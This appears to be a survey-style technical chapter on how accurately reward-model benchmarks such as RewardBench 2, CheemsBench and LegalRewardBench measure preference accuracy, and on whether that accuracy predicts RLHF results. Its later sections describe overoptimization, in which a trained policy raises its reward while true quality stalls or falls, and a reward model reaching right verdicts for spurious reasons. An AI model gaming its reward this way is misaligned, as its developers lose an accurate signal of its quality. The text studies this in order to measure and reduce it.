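A benchmark is a sample of the comparisons a reward model might have to make. A model's accuracy on the benchmark can differ from its accuracy in use because the sample is small, mixes domains in different proportions from real use, or leaves some domains out. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces only the error from a small sample.

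### Sampling error

If a model ranks a share $a$ of $n$ independent, randomly drawn pairs correctly, an approximate 95% interval for its accuracy on all pairs of that kind is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, developed a way of ranking language models that relies partly on reward-model scores. To check those scores, they compared two reward models with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. One was an in-house classifier trained on more than five million human preferences, and the other was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Applying the formula to their results gives these intervals:

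| Domain | Pairs | In-house model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% ± 6.2 | 57.3% ± 6.9 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% ± 5.9 | 70.8% ± 8.1 |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% ± 6.3 | 65.5% ± 6.6 |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% ± 4.4 | 59.6% ± 5.0 |

The Skywork model's accuracy on mathematics could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 79%. Halving that interval would take four times as many pairs.

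For a difference between two domains, the errors of both scores count:

$$(a_1 - a_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n_2}}$$

If a model scores 92% on 100 commonsense pairs and 78% on 100 multicultural ones, the difference is 14 points, give or take about 10. The model is probably better on the commonsense pairs, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 24 points. In the table, the Skywork model scores 13.5 ± 10.7 points higher on mathematics than on coding. It scores 5.3 ± 10.5 points higher on mathematics than on the other expert subjects, which is compatible with no difference.

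When two models judge the same pairs, the uncertainty depends on how often only one of them is right. In the other expert subjects, the in-house model ranked 143 of the 200 pairs correctly and the Skywork model 131. If exactly one model was right on $d$ of the pairs, the in-house model's lead in percentage points is

$$6.0 \pm 0.98\sqrt{d - 0.72}$$

This interval excludes zero only if $d$ is 38 or less. Li and colleagues call their model substantially better in every domain, but they don't report $d$, so the claim is uncertain for these subjects. In the other three domains, the lead is too large to be sampling error, whatever $d$ is.

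Comparisons that share a prompt carry less information than the same number of unrelated comparisons. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) drew 7,838 comparisons from 1,146 prompts for one half of CheemsBench, a Chinese benchmark. An accuracy of 75% would have a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point if the comparisons were independent, but ±2.5 points if the model always ranked either all or none of the comparisons on a prompt correctly.

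Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap. Li and colleagues did so for their ranking of 18 language models, drawing a new set of questions with replacement and recalculating the ranking 100 times. The top three and bottom three models stayed within one place of their original rank, but in three of the four domains the 95% intervals for mid-ranked models covered four to six places.

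### Domain weights

An overall accuracy $A$ is a weighted average of the accuracies $a_d$ in its domains:

$$A = \sum_d w_d\, a_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

Changing the weights can change which model leads, as in this invented example:

| | Commonsense | Multicultural | Coherence | Equal weights | Weights of 60%, 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 62% | 72% | 76.0% | 83.2% |
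| Model B | 84% | 76% | 74% | 78.0% | 80.4% |

Model B leads when all domains are weighted equally, but model A leads if commonsense questions make up 60% of use. A model would stay ahead under any weights only if it were at least as accurate as the other in every domain.

Published rankings can also depend on how the domains are weighted. Malik and colleagues weight the six domains of RewardBench 2 equally and report 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 78.4 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. If the domains are weighted by their number of prompts instead, Gemini scores 80.4 and the Skywork model 84.4. Gemini is 12 to 13 points better on mathematics and precise instruction following, which are small domains, while the Skywork model is 16 points better on Focus, the largest.

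Neither set of weights reflects how often people make each kind of request. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) tested helpfulness and harmlessness separately and weighted them equally. GPT-4o came first overall, averaging 72.7% on helpfulness and 74.8% on harmlessness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth, with 77.2% and 64.1%. Claude would overtake GPT-4o if helpfulness counted for more than about 71% of the total. Most requests to a chatbot are not attempts to get harmful content, so weighting by frequency would probably put Claude ahead. A developer may still want to give harmlessness extra weight because errors there do more harm, but the result would then no longer estimate how often the model is right.

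### Domains with no test pairs

Reweighting can't help with a domain that has no test pairs. Suppose the tests cover a share $c$ of use, and the model's accuracy there is $a$. Its accuracy on the rest could be anything from 0% to 100%, so

$$c\,a \;\leq\; A \;\leq\; c\,a + (1 - c)$$

If the tests cover 80% of use at 90% accuracy, overall accuracy lies between 72% and 92%. The width of this range is the share of use the tests don't cover ($1-c$, here 20 points), so more pairs from the same domains would not narrow it.

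The lower limit would rise to 82% if we assumed that the model does at least as well as guessing elsewhere. That assumption is risky because accuracy can fall below chance, as INF-ORM-70B's did on commonsense pairs under one prompt.

A small test of the missing domain is much more useful. If the model ranks 35 of 50 pairs correctly, its accuracy in that domain is 70% ± 13 points. Because the domain makes up only a fifth of use, this adds ±2.5 points of uncertainty to the overall figure. Combined with 1,000 pairs from the domains already covered, the 50 new pairs give an overall accuracy of 86% ± 3 points.

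### What the main benchmarks contain

Two of the six benchmarks in the table below cover tasks that English tests miss. CheemsBench covers general requests in Chinese, and *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers Chinese legal work. WildChat, in the second row, is a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

| Benchmark | Language | Origin of prompts | Source of labels | Source of responses |
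|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | English | mostly unreleased questions to chatbots | programs, language models or people, depending on the domain | 20 language models and some people |
| RMB | English | real users' requests, mainly from WildChat | GPT-4 Turbo's scores | 14 language models |
| M-RewardBench | translations from English | RewardBench | labels of the English originals | RewardBench, translated |
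| CARB | ten languages | customs, opinion surveys, idioms, toxic text | reference texts or language-model judges | 24 language models |
| CheemsBench | Chinese | existing datasets and real users' instructions | people | 12 language models |
| LegalRewardBench | mainly Chinese | legal tasks, older benchmarks, exams | rubric scores that a person confirmed | about 30 language models |

None of the six contains preferences that people expressed in a language other than English or Chinese. Running more benchmarks doesn't always widen coverage. Malik and colleagues point out that RM-Bench, M-RewardBench and ReWordBench, which tests robustness to typos and paraphrases, all reuse RewardBench's prompts. Running all four therefore checks style, translation and wording without adding new questions.

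The source of the labels limits what a score can show about people. When Zhou and colleagues had annotators judge a sample of RMB's pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choices on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. Write $a$ for a model's accuracy against such labels, $q$ for the labels' agreement with people, and $h$ for the model's own agreement with people. Then, if no one may answer "tie",

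$$a + q - 1 \;\leq\; h \;\leq\; 1 - |a - q|$$

GPT-4o agreed with the labels on 81.5% of RMB's helpfulness pairs. If the labels agree with people on 75.4% of those pairs ($q$), GPT-4o could agree with people on anywhere from 57% to 94% of them. It would be 57% if GPT-4o departed from the labels only where they are right, and 94% if it did so only where they are wrong, because disagreeing with a wrong label means agreeing with people.

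RMB also has few of the easy comparisons that come up when a reward model is in use, because Zhou and colleagues filtered out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more on a five-point scale.

### Preferences on Chinese requests

For each CheemsBench prompt, Wen and colleagues collected five responses. Annotators compared them three at a time, in five overlapping groups, and different people handled different groups. Their choices could form a loop, with response A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. An algorithm gave the responses in a loop the same rank, and the test pairs came from the resulting ranking. Only about 71% of the possible pairs, ten per prompt, reached the benchmark. The rest were ties and unresolved conflicts, so accuracy would probably be lower on the full set.

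These are the results on prompts from existing datasets and on instructions from real users:

| Reward model | RewardBench | CheemsBench, existing prompts | CheemsBench, users' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3% | 75.1% | 73.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1% | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4% | 71.5% | 67.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.4% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
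| CheemsRM | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

RM-Mistral scores 14 points below the first Skywork model on RewardBench but only three or four points below it on CheemsBench. Most of the newer models' advantage on RewardBench disappears on Chinese requests.

RewardBench and CheemsBench differ in their labels as well as their language. Most RewardBench labels are verifiable, while CheemsBench records what people preferred. Wen and colleagues treat the lower scores on CheemsBench as a weakness in Chinese settings. Liu and colleagues tested the first three models in the table on another set of human preferences, the Chatbot Arena votes in a benchmark called PPE, and all three scored even lower, between 60.6% and 63.6%. A switch from verifiable errors to human preferences can therefore lower a model's score by 30 points without a switch to Chinese.

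Wen and colleagues' training experiments also suggest that language is not the main problem. They trained the same 72-billion-parameter language model on each of several preference datasets. Training on UltraFeedback, an English dataset, gave 76.8% accuracy on the existing prompts and 74.8% on users' instructions. The best of the existing Chinese datasets gave 72.8% and 68.2%.

Training on human judgements for only 3,260 Chinese prompts, which the researchers collected in the same way as the test labels, gave accuracies of 85.2% and 82.3%. The highest achievable accuracy must therefore be well above what the public models reached, so noisy labels can't explain most of those models' errors. Some of the gain may still be specific to this benchmark, because a model trained on these judgements can learn how annotators following the same procedure settle close cases.

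### Chinese legal work

LegalRewardBench has five parts: recalling legal knowledge, understanding documents, analysing facts and evidence, predicting decisions such as sentences, and drafting documents. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, using a reference answer. A program or a language model then scored the responses against the rubric. In each pair, the chosen response had to score at least 10% higher than the rejected one and rank in the top half. A person then judged each pair, and Huang and colleagues kept the 1,331 pairs where the person agreed with the automatic scores.

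| Model | Use | RewardBench 2 | LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | prompted as a judge | not reported | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | prompted as a judge | not reported | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | classifier | 78.4 | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted as a judge | not reported | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | 84.1 | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | prompted as a judge | not reported | 67.4% |

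The Llama version of the Skywork model leads the Qwen3 version by 5.7 points on RewardBench 2 but trails it by about 7 points on Chinese legal work, a gap well outside sampling error. The two models come from the same training project but start from different language models, and Qwen3 may be better at Chinese. The legal benchmark can't separate the effect of law from the effect of language, because all its questions are about law and nearly all are in Chinese.

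Prompted general-purpose models took the first 14 places, which Huang and colleagues suggest is because general preference data hardly transfer to law. However, most of those 14 models are far larger than the specially trained reward models, which have at most 8 billion parameters. The trained Skywork classifiers scored 2.5 and 3.5 points higher than prompted language models of the same family and size. Each difference could be due to chance, but neither is evidence that general preference training is useless for law.

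Some of the judges' errors came from missing legal knowledge. Adding the reference answer to the input raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. But on drafting tasks, two of the five models tested this way did worse with the reference, perhaps because a good legal document can differ greatly from any single reference answer.

Training on legal data helped less. GPT-5.2 scored responses against reference answers to create 39,000 legal pairs, and Qwen3-8B was trained on them. It scored 79.0% when trained as a generative reward model and 73.0% when trained as a classifier, compared with 75.7% for the untrained judge.

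### Overlap between training and test data

A reward model can score well on a benchmark because it has already seen some of the pairs. If a share $s$ of the test pairs was in the training data and the model has learned all of them, its measured accuracy is

$$s + (1-s)\,a$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on new pairs. With $a$ at 75% and an overlap of 20%, the model scores 80%.

Overlap between training and test data is hard to rule out when training sets are very large. Liu and colleagues gathered the Skywork-Reward-V2 training pairs from more than 40 public sources, and RMB's prompts come mainly from a public collection. RewardBench 2 is better protected because most of its prompts were previously unpublished, although its safety prompts come from an existing dataset. Reward models trained after its release could have been trained on any of it.

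Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on its pairs, by repeatedly choosing whichever version of a model scores best. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models without tuning them to RewardBench 2. Scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed more closely for these models than for models from other developers. The researchers suggest that other developers may have optimised for the original RewardBench.

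A leaderboard is also less informative when its models share training data. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench had the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. If these models all do well on a new test, that is much weaker evidence than 16 independent successes.

Li and colleagues offer a statistical way to look for leaked items in tests of language models. They estimate the probability $p$ that a given model answers a given question correctly, based on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They then compare this with the result $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

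$$\text{residual} = \frac{y - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

A large positive residual means an unexpected success. For example, GPT-4.1 had an estimated 4% chance of completing a particular number sequence correctly but got it right, which gives a residual of 4.8. Many online collections include puzzles of this kind, so this one may have been in the model's training data. The model may also have guessed, since a random choice among the four answers would be right 25% of the time.

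To test the method, the researchers changed between 0.5% and 5% of the recorded failures into successes. Compared with estimates made from the original data, an altered result had a higher residual than an unaltered one more than 99.5% of the time. But they altered only failures by weaker models on hard questions, where a success is most surprising. A strong model that had memorised questions of medium difficulty would be much harder to detect. Researchers could apply the method to reward models, since leaderboards already have many models' verdicts on the same pairs.

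### What an accuracy report should state

An average score over several domains works well as a starting point for choosing among a hundred reward models. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven tests, and the models' average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on those tests. Huang and colleagues used ten reward models for best-of-four selection on 50 questions from each of two other Chinese legal tests, and the rank correlation with LegalRewardBench scores was 0.98. Both groups of models varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. An average is less useful for choosing between the last few candidates, because their averages may differ by less than the sampling error even when their strengths lie in different domains.

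For that choice, a developer needs the accuracy in each domain with its interval, and enough detail about the test to interpret it. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on LegalRewardBench, a full report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by domain | knowledge 77.1% ± 4.7; understanding 70.6% ± 5.9; analysis 84.1% ± 3.7; decisions 79.7% ± 4.6; drafting 72.6% ± 7.9 |
| Chance level | 50% |
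| Human agreement | 79.2% with ties, 83.9% without, from a check of 5% of the pairs |
| Source of labels | rubric scores that a person confirmed, with the other pairs dropped |
| Format | pairs; the model scores each response separately and doesn't receive the reference answer |
| Not tested | most other languages and legal systems; the preferences of people without legal training |

The human-agreement figures are also uncertain. The 64.7% agreement reported for the analysis domain comes from only five per cent of its pairs, or about 19, so it has an interval of roughly ±21 points.

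The last row matters most to developers whose users differ from the people and cases in the test. For example, someone building an assistant for tenants in Spain can't assume that any of these accuracies apply. They could collect 100 pairs from tenants and measure accuracy on their questions to within about 9 points.

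## Whether accuracy predicts how the trained model behaves

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's high-scoring responses more common, while the responses in the test set stay fixed. Some responses score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The policy may therefore come to write responses unlike any in the test set, and a growing share of them may be overrated. Researchers call this overoptimization when the reward keeps rising but true quality stalls or falls.

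### How much of a score gain is real

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, an earlier study from the group behind CheemsBench, use a simple model of a reward model's errors. Each score $r$ is the response's true quality $r^*$ plus independent noise $z$:

$$r = r^* + z$$

If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected true quality of a response with score $r$ is

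$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r] = d\,r, \qquad d = \frac{\text{Var}(r^*)}{\text{Var}(r^*) + \text{Var}(z)}$$

so $d$ is the share of a score gain that is real. Under these assumptions, accuracy on randomly drawn pairs determines $d$. Wen and colleagues compute the relationship numerically, but it simplifies to

$$d = \cos^2\big(\pi\,(1 - \text{accuracy})\big)$$

An accuracy of 90% gives $d = 0.90$, 80% gives $d = 0.65$, and 70% gives $d = 0.35$. At 80% accuracy, a response that scores 3 points above average should be about 2 points above average in quality.

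In this model a higher score always means higher expected quality, so stronger optimisation can't lower expected quality. But real errors often depend on the response, and stronger selection can then lower quality, as in the earlier example of rare dangerous responses that score highest. Wen and colleagues found both patterns in best-of-N selection. In one set of comparisons, true quality hardly fell as selection became stronger. In another, it fell with nearly every reward model, although some were about as accurate as those in the first set.

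### Accuracy and regret in synthetic experiments

Regret is the quality lost by optimising a reward model instead of what people want. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true quality of a policy's responses, and compare the trained policy $\pi$ with the best and worst policies $\pi'$ within a fixed distance of the starting policy:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

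A regret of 0 means that no policy within that distance is better. Nobody can find the best policy in practice, so Wen and colleagues use an estimate. They start from one policy $\pi_0$ and optimise it twice with the same settings, once for the reward model, which gives $\pi$, and once for the true reward, which gives $\pi^*$. They then calculate

$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

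If optimizing for the true reward raises average quality from 2 to 6 and optimizing for the reward model raises it from 2 to 5, the reward model achieves 0.75 of the true reward's improvement. A higher share means less regret.

The true reward behind human choices is unknown, so the researchers used reward models in its place. They trained ten on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible gain. The correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Combinations with similar accuracy often had quite different shares of the gain.

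The 90 combinations overlap heavily because they come from only ten models. Those models differ mainly in label noise. Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data and starting models, so accuracy may predict their results less well.

The researchers also checked whether accuracy in one category predicts results in the same category:

| Category | Correlation under best-of-N | Correlation under PPO |
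|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |

Under selection, accuracy on mathematics predicted results on mathematics far better than accuracy in any other category (0.61 against at most 0.34). Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics was almost useless for predicting those results, and accuracy on safety predicted them better (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during training because one policy learns from all of them. Low accuracy on multicultural pairs therefore suggests that selection will work poorly on multicultural prompts, but in reinforcement learning the harm might appear in another domain.

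Accuracy was slightly more predictive when the test set had five responses per prompt instead of two. The rank correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For PPO, the most informative pairs were a high-ranking response and a middle-ranking one, probably because the policy soon stops producing poor responses. Expected calibration error was barely predictive, with rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

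### Human votes on nine trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests which measures in its benchmark predict the results of training. The benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena and a second set of responses that programs can check for correctness. The researchers trained one policy with each of nine popular reward models and judged the policies by people's votes.

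Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. For each prompt, the researchers used the reward model's highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a response from a random position in its ranking as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

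The best policy had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained language model. Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training with those reward models brought no measurable benefit. Among the measures in PPE, accuracy on the human choices predicted the Arena scores best, and Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77. A coarser measure, whether a reward model ranks 20 language models in the same order as people, had almost no predictive value. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores across the nine reward models.

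The setup favours PPE somewhat. Its test labels and the final votes come from the same website, so a reward model that fits the tastes of Arena users would do well on both. Some of the researchers had also built the two Athene reward models, whose policies finished first and second. DPO is also an easier case than reinforcement learning. The language model wrote all the responses before training began, so the policy couldn't drift towards new responses that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may give different results.

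They also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average did. For each category $d$, they rescaled accuracy $a_d$ using the mean and standard deviation across the reward models:

$$z_d = \frac{a_d - \text{mean}_d}{\text{standard deviation}_d}$$

Each reward model was then summarised by a low, middle or high value among its rescaled accuracies $z_d$. The correlation with the Arena scores was highest, at 0.80, when the summary used a value near the low end. The rescaling accounts for the domains' different accuracy ceilings by comparing each model with its competitors in the same domain.

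Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. In an average, ten extra points on commonsense offset ten lost on multicultural questions. But a policy trained on both kinds of prompt gains little from slightly better commonsense scores, and it may learn bad habits wherever the scores are misleading. A reward model with a large domain gap may therefore be a worse choice than a more even one with the same average. The evidence is thin, since nine reward models are too few to establish that 0.80 is better than 0.77, and the categories were ones such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts. The fall of up to 32 points on CultureForest after training with a general Skywork classifier is at least consistent with their explanation.

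### Reward variance and slow learning

A policy can also learn badly from a reward model that makes no ranking errors. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's own responses to a prompt are spread:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

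Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses from the policy. Responses that it almost never writes contribute almost nothing, however extreme their scores.

Their main theorem concerns the time $t_\gamma$ that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount $\gamma$. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and training prompts $S$,

$$t_\gamma = \Omega\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\,\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}\right)$$

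The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". The minimum training time grows as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum ten times as long. The bound holds whether "average reward" means the reward model's average score or average true quality.

A simplified policy with one adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ for each response $y$ shows why. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$, and the gradient of the average score is

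$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

Squaring these terms and adding them up gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)^2 \;\leq\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)^2 = \text{Var}[r]$$

because no probability exceeds 1. If the variance is tiny, the gradient is tiny too, and the objective is nearly flat around the current policy. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small.

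In the following invented example, two reward models both score responses between 0 and 1. The policy writes the first three responses equally often and almost never writes gibberish.

| Response | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 0.00 | 0.3 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while model B gets three right, no better than guessing. But nearly the whole range of A's scores lies between gibberish and everything else. The simplified policy's true quality initially rises 40 times as fast with B's scores as with A's. B's errors matter little here because it gives the good response by far the highest score. In best-of-N selection, however, A could never do worse than B, because a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, as Razin and colleagues prove.

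The same reasoning underlies the second theorem. For any starting policy of the simplified kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which the gain takes arbitrarily long, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but produces the gain quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than all the others. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, since a policy benefits only from score differences between responses it generates.

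The theorems describe possible outcomes, some of which a developer can avoid. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, normally divides the scores on each prompt by their standard deviation. This would put model A slightly ahead of model B in the example. Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, an algorithm without this division, but they also ran some tests with GRPO and report that their conclusions apply to it.

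For the main experiments, they treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some written by the policy (a small language model, Pythia-2.8B) and some from UltraFeedback. They also made an altered version of the true reward that keeps its ranking but squeezes the scores together. All the models' scores were on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models:

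| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

True quality rose much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models improved true quality more than the true reward did. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and sometimes fell.

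After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The published rank correlations are consistent with a sample of six reward models, the five trained ones and the squeezed reward. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so only the squeezed reward separates their effects. Razin and colleagues built that reward to have perfect accuracy and low variance, and they acknowledge that the negative correlations are partly a result of this design.

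High variance isn't enough either. In another experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, and training with it didn't improve true quality more than training with the others. The best of the four reward models depended on the starting policy.

### Selection and training with the same reward models

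Malik and colleagues tested selection and training with some of the same reward models. In the best-of-16 test, which gave the correlation of 0.87, all the responses came from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The researchers had also tried stronger policies, but so many of those responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The high correlation may therefore not hold for a strong policy on tasks it already does well.

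For the training test, they used PPO to train the same policy with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. These are the results by type of reward model:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, training data includes Tulu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
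| Built from Tulu, trained only on Skywork preferences | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 |

The highest-scoring reward model, at 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score is almost no help in predicting the result, since all nine policies finished within 1.2 points of each other.

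Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage has a narrow meaning here, since the Tulu and Llama Instruct models both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Preference data doesn't explain the gap, because one of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the Tulu preferences alone, as were several of the Tulu-based ones. It scored 69.5 on RewardBench 2, about ten points higher than those Tulu-based models, but the policy trained with it reached only 56.4.

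The cause of the gap is unclear. The researchers found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model's family, but they didn't show that this explains the training results. Reward variance could be involved, since a reward model from another lineage might give the policy's responses more similar scores, but the researchers didn't report the variance for these runs. Changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point did not remove the gap. All the runs used the same starting policy, so the size of the effect may differ with others.

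The correlation depends largely on which reward models are included. Across all 17, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of about 0.72 with PPO results, but without the three models trained on flipped labels, the correlation is about −0.72. The negative correlation comes from the Llama-based reward models, which had the highest scores but a different lineage from the policy being trained, and not from higher accuracy making the policies worse. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results is still about 0.65.

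### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

Tests of generative reward models can also examine the reasons the models write. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two such models whose accuracies differ by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, and uses each model to train the policy Qwen3-8B. The policy kept improving on separate tests when Qwen3-14B was the reward model, but with RRM-32B its results on those tests declined while its reward rose.

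The researchers suspected that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a poor reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it had bullet points. To measure this, they gave Gemini 3 Pro the correct label for each test pair or, for one benchmark, comments from several human reviewers, and had it write a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro then identified the facts in the reference that decide the case, checked whether the reward model's explanation named them, and gave a yes-or-no judgment.

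This produces two new figures. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose explanation fails the check. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and an explanation that passes, so

$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had similar accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%). RRM-32B had a higher spurious correctness (59.0%, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B), which gives it a lower fidelity score (30.6%, compared with 44.5%).

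Lai and colleagues report how well accuracy and the fidelity score predict the average test results of the trained policies. Their published figures fit seven reward models: RRM-32B, two Qwen3 models and four further-trained versions of those two. The last two columns, calculated from the results for individual models, leave out RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, six | Fidelity, six |
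|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

One reward model, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, accuracy is a fairly good predictor, though the fidelity score is still better on all three benchmarks. Developers would still want a warning about a model like RRM-32B, which only the fidelity score provided.

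The training experiments are stronger evidence that the reasons matter. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as reward models, rewarding them either for every correct verdict or only for correct verdicts whose explanations also passed the check. Policies trained with the reward models that had to give sound reasons averaged 59.7 and 61.7, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for those trained with the verdict-only models and 53.9 for the starting policy.

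The fidelity score doesn't always track the trained policy's performance. Verdict-only training lowered Qwen3-14B's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy's average score rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. The largest gains came on WildBench and Arena-Hard, where language models judge the answers, while mathematics scores stayed level or fell. Gemini's explanations may favour the same qualities as those judges. The method also can't assess classifier reward models, because they give no reasons.

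### Reconciling the results

The studies' findings differ less than their correlations suggest. The intervals below are rough because they are calculated as if the reward models were independent, but many share training data or a base model.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Correlation with accuracy | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | best-of-16 selection | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
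| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Malik and colleagues, without flipped labels | PPO | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
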